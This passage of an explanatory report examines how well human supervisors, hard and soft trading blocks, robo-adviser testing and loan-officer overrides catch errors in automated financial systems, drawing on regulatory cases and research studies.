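In the 2022 case, automatic controls cancelled or suspended more than 90% of the erroneous basket by value, and the trader cancelled most of the rest. The soft blocks and the two monitoring teams stopped none of it. The soft blocks detected the error and could have stopped the whole basket, but the trader didn't heed them.

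This is a strong argument for hard blocks, but people still have to choose the limits. Citigroup's system suspended trading in a stock when its price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed it until after the error two years later. At 15%, the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The FCA found that it would have suspended more at 5%.

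People also have to stop colleagues from weakening the limits. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed a mandatory limit on the size of electronic price quotes about 985 times without the required approval. Only 31 changes raised the limit, but the traders didn't know they needed permission for any of them. A certified supervisor might well have prevented more harm by spending an afternoon reviewing the limits and who could change them than by watching the screen all year.

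A hard block stops any order over its limit, whether the order is mistaken or just unusual. A limit low enough to catch every error would also stop many legitimate trades, especially on volatile days. Hard blocks therefore suit actions that are almost never right, such as selling $444 billion of shares in a morning. A $500 million sale could be either a mistake or a legitimate client order, so the firm still needs a person to examine it.

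None of the four accounts reports that a kill switch stopped the trading quickly. A switch helps only after someone has recognised the problem and decided to use it, and Knight spent most of its 45 minutes on those two steps. At Citigroup in 2022, the trader took more than ten minutes to notice the problem and about three and a half to cancel.

### What regulators have found since

Reviews of firms that haven't had a disaster are more favourable. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms of different sizes that trade with their own money. The regulator read their latest self-assessments, validation reports and supporting documents, requested data, and met the firms.

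All ten firms had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. At many firms, an order that broke a limit couldn't leave the internal server. Firms introduced algorithms cautiously, often with small pilot trades, and many repeated the full approval process when an established algorithm moved to a new market. Some also looked for changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor, which is a way to measure the errors that the approval process missed.

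The weaknesses were mostly in the human part of the system. Besides the gaps in technical knowledge described earlier, the FCA found that some compliance staff had little oversight of the trading controls and understood them poorly. In some cases it was unclear who was responsible for a control. Some firms tested their algorithms against too narrow a range of market conditions, and some that bought algorithms didn't properly understand how the developers had built them.

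Some firms were also short of staff for market abuse surveillance, with a few people investigating a significant volume of alerts. Firms without formal procedures often took longer to close alerts. The FCA doesn't say how many alerts each person handled or what share of real abuse staff missed.

The review therefore shows that the firms had controls, but it gives much less evidence of how well their staff would respond to a fault. The FCA doesn't report introducing errors deliberately or timing how quickly staff responded to alarms. In *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, the FCA disclosed that it had required attestations, or formal assurances of progress, from two of the ten firms and had made no further data requests since completing the review.

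The 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets prompted regulators across the EU to examine the same kind of controls in 2024. They found that most firms had pre-trade controls on orders, but that practices differed and were "not always robust". In response, the EU's securities markets regulator, ESMA, published its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* in February 2026, with non-binding guidance that addresses several of the failures above.

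ESMA doesn't count a block as hard if a trader or trading desk can override it. Any change to the limits should involve risk and compliance staff, and traders shouldn't be able to get around a block by splitting an order into smaller ones. Firms should apply limits to the running total of the small orders as well as to each one. That check is meant to catch loops like Knight's, in which each order looked acceptable on its own.

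ESMA recommends requiring traders to take an active step to dismiss a soft-block warning, such as re-entering the order's details. This is better than an "OK" button, but the Citigroup trader could have typed 58 million into the wrong field twice. A better test of whether the trader understood the order would be to ask for the dollar value of the whole basket and compare the answer with the system's total.

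ESMA also says that repeated soft blocks should alert the monitoring staff. It doesn't accept the head of the trading desk as an independent monitor, or an IT department, because IT lacks the powers and tools to challenge a trader. At Citigroup the alerts reached people outside the trader's desk, so independence alone would not have been enough. Those people also needed time, training and a clear duty to call the trader.

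### The interventions nobody publishes

Enforcement cases are a poor guide to how often supervisors fail. Regulators investigate when something has gone badly wrong, so public documents rarely mention a monitor who phones a trader after ten seconds and stops a faulty order. The Chicago Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, noted in 2010 that many algorithmic errors may also stay hidden because high-frequency trading firms are often privately owned and have no customers.

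Two years later the Chicago Fed interviewed staff at more than 30 technology vendors, brokers, trading firms, exchanges and clearing houses. Investment Executive's *High speed trading presents risks to market safety* reports that two of the four clearing dealers, two thirds of the proprietary trading firms and every exchange had experienced at least one out-of-control algorithm. But the SEC (2013) brought its first case under its 2010 market access rule, against Knight, only in October 2013. The interviews show that the published cases are a small part of the total, but they didn't establish how many of the incidents people had stopped in time.

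Suppose, for example, that one group of firms has 1,000 faults in a year and its supervisors stop 950, while another group has 100 faults and its supervisors stop 50. Each group is left with 50 failures, and if one failure in ten leads to a published case, each produces five. Both groups then have the same public record, although one group's supervisors stopped 95% of faults and the other's stopped 50%.

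The selection of cases can also make supervisors look better than they were. An algorithm that trades at slightly bad prices for months may lose more than one with a single dramatic error, but regulators won't investigate if nobody notices. The cases also leave out false alarms, such as when a monitor shut down a sound strategy.

Comparing controls within a single case avoids part of the problem, since the blocks and the monitors at Citigroup were dealing with the same faulty basket. But there is a case to study only because both let some of the basket through. If the covering desk had called the trader at 08:57, the sales would have been small and there might have been no fine to report. The comparison is therefore good evidence of how each control can fail, but only weak evidence of the failure rates.

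Firms hold some of the missing data. ESMA expects them to record at least how often each control is triggered. These records would be much more useful if firms also noted whether the order was really wrong and who stopped it. Firms could also review a random sample of closed alerts to find any that staff had wrongly dismissed, as the FCA found some firms doing with market-abuse alerts.

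## Who checks automated investment advice and account approvals?

A faulty robo-adviser usually causes harm much more slowly than a faulty trading algorithm, so people have more time to catch the fault, but they may still miss it. At Betterment, a large American robo-adviser, two coding errors each lasted more than two and a half years, and the firm learned of both only because an outsider asked a question.

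### From questionnaire to tax trade

A robo-adviser's software turns the client's answers to the questionnaire into a risk score, often by adding up points. A saver who won't need the money for 20 years and could tolerate a large fall in its value might score 8 out of 10 and get a portfolio of 80% shares and 20% bonds. The software then buys exchange-traded funds in those proportions. These funds hold many shares or bonds but trade like a single share.

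Price changes then move the portfolio away from its target. If the saver puts $8,000 in shares and $2,000 in bonds, and the shares rise by 25% while the bonds stay flat, shares grow from the target of 80% of the account to 83%. The software rebalances the account by selling $400 of shares and buying bonds with the money.

Some American robo-advisers also offer tax-loss harvesting. Suppose a fund that cost $5,000 is now worth $4,000. The software sells it and buys a different fund with similar holdings. The client's investments barely change, but the client now has a $1,000 loss to set against taxable gains, which saves $150 this year at a tax rate of 15%. The client may only be postponing some of that tax, because the replacement fund cost less and will produce a larger taxable gain if its price recovers. The client can't use the loss that year if they buy the same or a nearly identical fund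 within 30 days of the sale, which is called a wash sale.

The table shows where a person could check a fully automated service, and who typically does.

| Step | What a person could check | Who typically looks |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Whether the answers are complete, consistent and current | Nobody, unless the software flags an answer or the client calls |
| Risk score and portfolio | Whether the portfolio suits this client | Designers, when they write and test the scoring rules |
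| Rebalancing | Whether the trades return the account to its target | Staff who read reports of unusual results |
| Tax trades | Whether the software takes the losses it should and avoids wash sales | The same staff, and clients who read their statements |

Canada is an exception, since a registered representative there remains responsible for whether each client's portfolio is suitable.

### What examiners found

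In November 2021 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published *Observations from Examinations of Advisers that Provide Electronic Investment Advice*, which covers firms that advise savers or workplace pension plans and firms that supply their software to other advisers. The law firm Dechert's *SEC Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert Regarding Electronic Investment Advice* (2021) reports that nearly all of the examined firms received a deficiency letter, which lists the ways a firm falls short of the rules.

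Most of the firms had inadequate compliance programmes. Some had no written procedures, while others had procedures that they hadn't tested, hadn't put into practice, or hadn't adapted to automated advice. A typical gap was having no procedure for assessing whether the algorithms worked as intended. Many firms didn't test whether the software's advice matched their clients' objectives, and some based advice on only a few pieces of information about the client. NAPA's *SEC Warns of Robo-Adviser, Discretionary Program Compliance Issues* also reports that many didn't periodically check whether accounts still met clients' needs.

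The SEC gave these results as "most" and "many" rather than as percentages. The only count in Dechert's account, "more than two dozen advisers", refers to a review of programmes that manage many clients' portfolios in much the same way. A deficiency letter also doesn't measure harm, since a firm with no written testing procedure may still give good advice, although it would have trouble proving that it does.

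Some firms did better, testing their algorithms at least quarterly and involving other teams, such as compliance or internal audit, as well as the developers. Firms with adequate compliance programmes weren't cited for problems in managing portfolios. That may be because the programmes worked, or because careful firms tend to do most things well. Even at firms that produced reports of unusual results, the readers were often the algorithm's own designers. Designers are well placed to understand a strange result, but they may share the assumption that caused it.

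British examiners had already found similar weaknesses in 2018. The FCA's *Automated investment services* describes a review of seven online portfolio managers, which made up more than half of that market, and three firms whose software gave one-off advice. Some of the portfolio managers didn't ask about clients' knowledge and experience, because they considered their service suitable for everyone. Most couldn't show that they had adequate, up-to-date information about existing clients. Some of the advice services didn't collect enough information about debts and other outgoings.

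The FCA also found that human advisers sometimes intervened in the automated process without recording what they had done. Without a record, the firm can't tell whether those advisers made the recommendations better or worse. Many firms made significant changes after the FCA wrote to them.

Inadequate client questionnaires are still a problem. In April 2026 the French markets regulator, the AMF, published the results of inspections at four investment platforms, according to Crowdfund Insider's *France Cautions Consumers, Platforms on Quality Information in Rising Digital Investment Marketplace*. The AMF's *In an increasingly digital investment landscape* (2026) warns that asking too few questions about complex products, or asking overly broad ones, is likely to make suitability checks less reliable. Some of these platforms mainly take orders from clients, so the results apply only partly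 to robo-advisers.

### Wealthfront's missing check

In December 2018, the SEC brought its first enforcement actions against robo-advisers, including one against Wealthfront, which then managed over $11 billion. For more than three and a half years, Wealthfront had told clients that it monitored all their accounts to avoid any trade that might cause a wash sale. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018), nobody had programmed the software to do this. At least 31% of the accounts enrolled in tax-loss harvesting had wash sales.

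Someone reviewing recommendations one at a time would probably have missed the problem, because each trade could be sensible on its own. The software might sell a bond fund at a loss to reduce the client's tax, then buy the same fund two weeks later to rebalance the portfolio. A reviewer can see the fault only by comparing the two trades and knowing what the firm has promised.

The fault was common enough to appear in a small sample. If 31% of accounts were affected, a random sample of ten would have about a 98% chance (1 − 0.69¹⁰) of including at least one of them. But to recognize the fault, the reviewer would have needed to read each account's full trading history and look for matching purchases. Software could do that for every client by listing all sales at a loss and searching the 30 days before and after each one for purchases of the same fund.

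The harm was small for most clients. Wash sales made up about 2.3% of the tax losses that Wealthfront harvested from 2014 to 2016, and they generally postpone a tax benefit rather than eliminate it. Wealthfront could reasonably have tolerated a few wash sales to keep portfolios balanced if it had told its clients. It paid a $250,000 penalty, which also covered improper use of testimonials and payments to bloggers who referred clients.

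### Betterment's three faults

Betterment's problems also involved tax-loss harvesting but had several causes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023) puts the total loss at about $4 million in potential tax benefits. The averages in the table are calculated from the SEC's figures.

| Fault | Period | Clients or accounts that lost out | Lost tax benefits | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
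| Software scanned accounts every other trading day, not daily as advertised | January 2016 to April 2019 | About 25,000 | $1.9m | About $76 |
| Undisclosed limits on harvesting for clients who combined Betterment's portfolios with another manager's | September 2017 to January 2019 | At least 3,200 | $1m | About $310 |
| Two coding errors that switched harvesting off | November 2015 to January 2019 | At least 700 | $1.1m | About $1,570 |

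Betterment reduced the scanning deliberately, because of constraints on trading volume. It didn't analyse the likely effect on clients, and it continued to advertise daily scans. The limits on combined portfolios were also deliberate, and arguably good for clients, because two managers might use the same fund, and selling it in one portfolio while buying it in the other could cause a wash sale. In both cases the software did what its engineers intended, so it would have passed a test against its specification. To find the fault, someone had to compare the software's behaviour with what Betterment had told its clients.

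The coding errors were ordinary malfunctions. One stopped two databases from exchanging information properly and affected at least 150 accounts. The other affected more than 600 accounts held in joint trusts. These clients had turned harvesting on, but the software never scanned their accounts.

A reviewer who sampled accounts could easily have missed these errors. About 275,000 accounts had used the service by January 2023. If 760 out of 275,000 accounts were faulty, a random sample of 100 would have only a 24% chance of including at least one, and the firm would need to sample nearly 1,100 to have a 95% chance. The real odds were somewhat better because fewer accounts used the service at the time. Even a reviewer who sampled a faulty account might not have noticed the missing tax trades, since an account without them looks normal when prices have been rising.

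A simple test could have found every affected account overnight, by comparing the list of clients who had turned harvesting on with the list of accounts the software had scanned. But a system-level test like this needs a reliable record of what the software was supposed to do. From March 2016 to October 2017, Betterment didn't keep accurate records of which clients had chosen the service, so it may not have been able to run the test for that period.

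Betterment also failed to work out and repair the damage to every affected account after inquiries exposed the errors. It learned of the joint-trust error in June 2018 from a client's inquiry and fixed it, but wrongly concluded that it hadn't hurt anyone and didn't notify the other affected clients. It learned of the database error in January 2019 after an outside adviser asked about the level of harvesting in some accounts. Betterment found that this error had lasted nearly three years, but its emails told clients only that they might have missed opportunities in 2018.

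Giving a named officer responsibility didn't solve the problem either. In July 2017 Betterment adopted a policy that required its chief compliance officer, or someone the officer chose, to assess whether software changes meant the firm should update what it told clients. The firm introduced the combined portfolios two months later but didn't explain their effect on harvesting for another 16 months. The SEC attributes this partly to a lack of procedures to ensure that engineers and compliance staff talked to each other. An engineer may regard less frequent scanning as a routine adjustment and not mention it to compliance officers, who then can't assess it. Similarly, some trading firms haven't clearly documented what counts as a material change, according to Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*.

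Betterment settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid a $9 million penalty into a fund for the affected clients. The SEC has since made this kind of mismatch a priority for its examiners, who planned to check in fiscal 2026 whether firms' controls match what they tell investors about automated tools, according to Dorsey & Whitney's *SEC 2026 Examination Priorities* (2025).

### Robinhood's approval bots

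Neither SEC order describes certified people who were supposed to approve each of the software's decisions. Robinhood, an American broker known for its trading app, did have such people. Its customers could apply to trade options, which are contracts to buy or sell something such as a share at a fixed price by a certain date. A buyer can lose the whole price of the contract, and some sellers can lose far more than they received. FINRA, the brokers' regulator, therefore requires firms to find out about a customer's finances, objectives and experience before a suitably qualified principal approves the account for options.

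Robinhood relied on algorithms it called "option account approval bots" to approve or reject customers by comparing the information they provided with the firm's eligibility criteria. In a June 2021 settlement, FINRA found that the firm had failed to exercise due diligence since it began to offer options in December 2017. Principals exercised only limited oversight of the bots, which often approved customers whose information was inconsistent or illogical. A hypothetical example is a 19-year-old who claims five years' experience of trading options, although brokers generally don't open accounts for anyone under 18.

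FINRA said Robinhood wrongly approved thousands of customers for options trading, but didn't give an exact count. Some didn't meet Robinhood's own criteria, and others had red flags in their accounts suggesting that options might not be appropriate for them.

The firm could have found the first group without human judgement by running every approved account through a separately written version of its criteria and listing the mismatches. It could also have submitted invented applications with contradictory answers to see how many the bots approved. The second group is harder to identify because a student with little income and a high tolerance for risk might be reckless, or might be investing an amount they can afford to lose. A principal could ask the applicant, but the bots had only the answers on the form.

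FINRA fined Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay about $12.6 million in restitution, plus interest. It was the largest financial penalty FINRA had ever imposed. The total doesn't measure the harm done by the approvals, because the settlement also covered system outages and false information given to customers. More than $7 million of the restitution was for the false information.

Of these cases, this one comes closest to certified people nominally supervising an automated approver. The principals seem to have examined too few approvals for anyone to know whether such people are bad at catching errors. But the case shows that a firm can employ qualified principals, as FINRA's general supervision rule also requires, and still leave most decisions to software. A regulator that only counted the principals and their certificates would not have found this problem.

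### Reviewing cases or testing the system

A robo-adviser applies the same rules to everyone, so there is good reason to spend most of the supervision budget on checking those rules. A human adviser who misunderstands bonds may harm a few hundred clients, but the same mistake in software could harm every client who gives a certain answer. Towler reports in *Advisers raise 'systemic mis-selling' risk of simplified advice models* that some advice firms told the FCA they feared an automated process could give unsuitable recommendations to whole groups of customers.

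Software is also unusually easy to test. A questionnaire with ten questions and four answers to each has about 1.05 million (4¹⁰) combinations of answers. No reviewer could read them all, but a computer could generate a portfolio for each one and check the portfolios against simple rules. For example, if two invented clients differ only in when they need the money, the one who needs it sooner should never get the riskier portfolio. The firm can repeat the test after every change to the code. If quarterly tests had caught Betterment's coding errors, each error would have lasted at most about three months instead of more than 30.

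The main weakness of such tests is that they cover only what their designers thought of. If the questionnaire has no question about debt, none of the million invented clients has any, and the recommendations may all pass. A person who phoned 50 real clients would probably soon find one with a high-interest credit-card balance who should pay it off before investing. Case review can therefore expose missing questions, one of the most common faults regulators have found.

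Case review worked in one Australian example from 2019, when the securities regulator, ASIC, read a sample of advice files from two online tools. *Lime FS Pty Ltd agrees to shut down digital advice tools* (ASIC, 2019) reports that the tools hadn't asked enough about clients' goals and finances, and that some recommendations conflicted with the client's goals or with each other. Lime FS shut down both tools. The reviewers didn't need to understand the code to see that two recommendations contradicted each other. But they worked for the regulator, and ASIC was also concerned about the firm's own ability to monitor the advice.

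The two methods work best in sequence. First, a reviewer or client notices a strange case, or someone complains about one. Staff then work out which rule or piece of code produced it and search all accounts for others affected. The firm can add that search to its regular tests. Reviewers should also choose some cases at random, rather than relying only on complaints and reports of unusual results.

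Checking automated investment advice requires an understanding of both clients and code, and it helps if different people provide each. Australia's guidance on digital advice allows one person to provide both, as an executive at a company that sells risk-profiling tools complained in Money Management's *ASIC robo guidance not adequate*. Someone who does both jobs may find faults faster, but if they misunderstand what the algorithm should do, nobody else will be there to notice.

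Dechert points out that American regulators tend to treat the consistency of automated advice as a failure to treat clients as individuals, when consistency is one of its main strengths. This is fair, and consistency is also why system-level tests are so informative. The firm also objects that regulators expect more coordination between compliance staff, investment managers and software developers than was practicable in 2021. This is less convincing because Betterment began in April 2021 to require compliance staff and specialists such as engineers to review product disclosures together every year. Betterment also gave engineers more detailed guidance on when to consult compliance about a change, which may matter more because an annual review could still leave a new fault in place for almost a year.

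## Do human reviewers improve automated credit decisions?

In lending, unlike in trading or robo-advice, people often review the software's recommendations one at a time, and the lender can later measure what many of those decisions cost. Researchers have found that some reviewers improved on the software and others made the lending worse. The difference depended largely on what information the reviewers had that the software lacked, and on whether their pay gave them a reason to use it well.

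### Scores, cut-offs and overrides

A lender turns a credit score into a decision by choosing a cut-off. Suppose a bank earns £600 on each repaid loan and loses £5,400 on each default. Leaving aside other costs, it breaks even when 10% of borrowers default, because 0.9 × £600 and 0.1 × £5,400 both equal £540. So it should approve applicants whose predicted risk of default is below 10% and reject the rest.

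Many lenders use two cut-offs. The software might approve applicants whose predicted risk of default is below 7%, reject those above 13%, and refer the rest to a loan officer. This middle range, called the manual referral band, covers the cases where a little extra information can change the right decision. If an applicant's predicted risk is 8%, a new fact that is 1.3 times as likely to be true of a defaulter as of someone who repays pushes the risk above 10%. To push a 2% risk above 10%, the fact would have to be more than five times as likely to be true of a defaulter.

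In a low-side override, the officer approves an applicant whose score is too low, such as a nurse whose income fell during parental leave but who is now back at work. In a high-side override, the officer rejects an applicant whose score is high enough, such as a builder whose biggest customer has just gone bankrupt. Either kind raises the officer's detection rate if the software was wrong and the false-alarm rate if it was right.

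### Lenders who knew their customers

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019), a draft of a study published in a journal in 2020, tested what happens when lenders get more freedom to depart from a model. The 428 lenders were suppliers that offered trade credit, which lets business customers pay later. They subscribed to Credit2B, a company whose neural network scored each customer from 0 to 100 and recommended a credit limit. On 30 November 2018, Credit2B gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit. The other half saw only the recommendation, and neither group knew about the experiment.

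Many of the lenders had to document each loan with a Credit2B report, and their employers limited how far they could depart from it. Moving the slider changed the report itself, so lenders could use their own judgement and still comply. The slider didn't give them any new information. Suppliers can already learn things the network doesn't know by visiting a customer's premises or discussing future orders. Of the six links between a certificate and its effect, the slider mainly strengthened the fifth, permission to act.

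Before the experiment, both groups already lent amounts that differed from the recommendations by about 51% on average, so the study compares more discretion with less, not human decisions with fully automated ones. After the treated lenders got the slider, their average gap grew by about 18 percentage points more than the control group's. Their total lending didn't measurably change. They made many small cuts and fewer but larger increases, and shifted credit toward customers with lower scores.

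Although the treated lenders lent more to customers whom the model rated as risky, they did better than the control group over the next two months. They had a 13% larger reduction in late payments and a larger fall in the chance that a debt went to a collection agency. Their customers' scores from Experian, a credit agency whose model doesn't use Credit2B's lending data, also improved by 2 to 3 points more on a 100-point scale.

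Nearly all of this improvement came from decisions about private companies that had no social media accounts. For listed companies, and for private ones with accounts, the extra discretion made no measurable difference, presumably because the model already had enough public information about them. Lenders were also more likely to have written comments about the customers for whom they departed furthest from the model. One comment recorded a customer's assurance that "we will eventually pay you guys". A model given only the record of late payments can't distinguish this customer from one who has stopped answering the phone.

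The extra discretion made payment worse among customers that many suppliers were competing for. Lenders may have accepted this risk to win business, since their orders grew by 68% more than the control group's. But this is weak evidence that the risk was worthwhile, because the effect is surprisingly large given that total lending hardly changed, and the order figures came mainly from contact with customers and their own projections.

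The study has other limits. Two months is a short time to judge credit, and a payment that is a few weeks late isn't necessarily a loss. Costello also sat on Credit2B's advisory board. The researchers didn't register their subgroups in advance, although an automated search for the customers whose treatment had changed most found similar groups.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern at a fintech company that lends to small businesses. Loan officers added more profit beyond what the AI's recommendations would have earned when they used more soft information, meaning impressions and facts that don't fit easily into a database. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the company's.

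### Loan officers with sales targets

A bank might hope to avoid such conflicts by removing its officers' discretion. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (2013), Berg, Puri and Rocholl studied a large European bank that had done this for consumer loans. Its model rated applicants from 1 (best) to 24 (worst), and the system automatically rejected anyone rated worse than the cut-off. Officers could not override a rejection, but they entered the applicant's details themselves and could change them and request a new rating.

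The officers had a strong reason to do so, because they could earn a bonus of up to 25% of their salary, which depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether borrowers defaulted. The bank's official records kept only the last rating for each application, but a little-used risk system had stored every attempt, generally without the officers' knowledge. This gave the researchers the full history of 242,011 applications from May 2008 to June 2010.

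In one case, an officer entered a customer's debts as €23,000 and got a rating of 12, one step worse than the cut-off. The officer reduced the debts to €10,000, raised the customer's monthly income by €50, and got an 11, which met the cut-off. The officer then corrected the debts to €19,000, but the application failed again, so the officer put them back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

In January 2009, the bank tightened its cut-off from 14 to 11 without lowering the officers' sales targets. This made it possible to see whether the repeated attempts shifted to the new cut-off.

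| | Cut-off of 14 (2008) | Cut-off of 11 (2009–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Average attempts when the first rating just passed | 2.09 | 1.93 |
| Average attempts when the first rating just failed | 3.23 | 2.76 |
| Default rate of loans that just passed after one or two attempts | 7.09% | 7.83% |
| Default rate of loans that just passed after more than two attempts | 12.15% | 10.11% |

Honest corrections can't easily explain these figures. Officers presumably make typing errors with all kinds of applicants, and correcting those errors should make the ratings more accurate. But the extra defaults appeared only at the cut-off, and when the cut-off changed, they appeared at the new one. Loans were also more likely to default if the officer had made the changes quickly or had reduced the applicant's recorded debts and costs.

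An officer who altered the figures to get an applicant past the cut-off was in effect making a low-side override, although the bank's rules allowed no overrides and its official records showed none. If the officers had been acting on good private information about these applicants, the loans should have performed at least as well as others with the same rating. Instead, they evidently used their knowledge of the cut-off and how to get past it. More experienced officers made more attempts, so experience didn't protect the bank. The published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), estimates that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

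Sales incentives can also lead officers to ignore what they know. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, studied an experiment in which a bank rewarded some officers for lending volume. Those officers made 31% more loans, and the default rate rose by 24%, even though the borrowers looked no different on paper. The officers had given more weight to the recorded data and overlooked unfavourable soft information. A bank that pays its reviewers this way loses much of the benefit of human review.

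### Reviewers who saw only what the software saw

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested reviewers who had neither extra information nor a sales target. The 1,411 participants were professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a loan or a job, based on the applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score.

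The applicants were 528 members of the public who had done two tasks. In the loan task, each received 100 units of experimental money, which an investment turned into 300, and chose how much to return. They returned 108 on average. In the job task, they did sums for five minutes. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had returned more money or completed more sums.

A third of the professionals had no AI. Another third saw ratings from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw ratings from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told those with AI which model they had, showed them how much weight it gave each characteristic, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

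The warning made no difference. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when a model strongly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Even this small influence changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals as a whole favoured women and Germans, although the bankers on their own showed no preference for either. The advantage for women disappeared with the fair model and became a disadvantage with the generic model, where Italians were also at a disadvantage. The professionals' own preferences also affected the choices, as they were less likely to choose applicants from the other country. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants said they put their employer's interests ahead of their own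 view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

The bankers' results show how little their judgement added.

| Average return on a loan of 100 | Applicants the bankers chose | Applicants the model preferred |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 109.1 | – |
| Fair model | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Generic model | 109.8 | 119.8 |

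The bankers did about as well as they would have by choosing at random. The comparison favors the models, though. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, reports that the researchers trained the models on data from these 528 applicants and didn't test them on a separate group. The models' lead would probably be smaller with new applicants. The bankers' task was also artificial, since they couldn't ask for a bank statement or call an employer.

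The professionals often disagreed with the software, so they weren't rubber-stamping, but their disagreement didn't improve the decisions. A regulator who judged oversight by how often people override the software would have rated them highly. The researchers had deliberately given the models only information that the professionals could also see, so the professionals had little to add except their own preferences.

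Lenders usually refer difficult cases to people, but the evidence conflicts on whether human judgement helps with them. HIIG, a German internet research institute, concludes from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car lending, found that loans approved by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than those approved by people. People and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on risky and complex ones.

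The two can be reconciled if whether an officer helps depends on why a case is difficult. An officer will help if an important fact is missing from the file and they can find it. When the difficulty is that dozens of known facts interact, the software is probably better at weighing them. A lender could therefore refer applicants whose files are thin or contradictory to an officer, instead of everyone whose score is near the cut-off.

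The instructions officers receive may also matter. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically. This is more promising than the flight-simulator experiment in which telling students they must verify an aid's instructions had little effect.

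### When the law counts a review as human

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a loan can be such a decision. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or made with the person's explicit consent, but in those cases the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. European guidance requires the reviewer to have the authority and capability to change the decision, according to an older post by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator.

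The word "solely" seemed to leave a gap, because a credit agency could argue that it only calculated scores, while the bank that used them could point to an employee who made the final decision. In a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

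This test is sensibly based on how much the score influences the result, rather than on whether a person signs the letter. But how often officers follow the score, like an approval rate, can't show whether they review cases well.

In February 2025 the Court ruled in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court decided that people in this position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of which personal data the system used and how. Providing a complicated formula isn't enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result may be. If the company says the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court must weigh the competing interests.

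The ruling can make an appeal more useful, although it doesn't define human review. An applicant who learns that their score would have been acceptable without a particular unpaid debt can reply that the debt belongs to someone else. Like the suppliers who knew their customers, the reviewer then has a fact that was missing from the original decision.

The UK has changed its version of Article 22. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Tighter restrictions still apply to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records.

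The ICO published draft guidance on this test for consultation on 31 March 2026. According to ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
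- take account of the relevant data.

The person should do this for every decision, before the organisation applies it. Occasional spot checks don't count, because they leave some decisions unreviewed. Neither does designing the system or just entering the data. In the ICO's example of a bank that sets credit-card limits automatically, nobody looks at a case unless the customer challenges it, so the original decision has no meaningful human involvement.

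Under this test, the automatic rejections at the bank that Berg and colleagues studied would probably count as solely automated, even though an officer sat at the keyboard for each one. But the officers influenced many of the results by changing the data. Such influence rightly does not count under the guidance, but a bank that relied on its written procedures might not know about it.

The ICO's criteria cover competence, information, authority and timing. They are more thorough than most of the financial rules on supervision, but they don't include a detection rate. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could see the relevant data, knew how the model weighed it and were completely free to disagree. With some training, they might well have met all five criteria without improving any loan portfolio. The test is also difficult to apply, and the ICO's (2026) draft impact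 assessment, published in May, refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

The new UK rules may at least reduce the number of token reviewers. Under a general ban on fully automated decisions, a lender could gain a legal advantage by adding a person to the process, even one who did little. If a lender can lawfully automate most decisions as long as it explains them and hears appeals, it has less reason to add such a person. It could then give its officers fewer cases and more time for each.

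### Overrides that nobody can score

To judge whether overrides help, a lender has to know what would have happened without them. For many overrides it can't find out, because it can't observe whether people who were denied a loan would have repaid it. Lakkaraju and colleagues called this the selective labels problem in 2017. A "label" is the outcome that shows whether a decision was right, and the decision itself determines which cases get one.

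| Software recommends | Officer decides | What the lender learns |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Whether the borrower repays |
| Reject | Approve (low-side override) | Whether the borrower repays |
| Approve | Reject (high-side override) | Nothing |
| Reject | Reject | Nothing |

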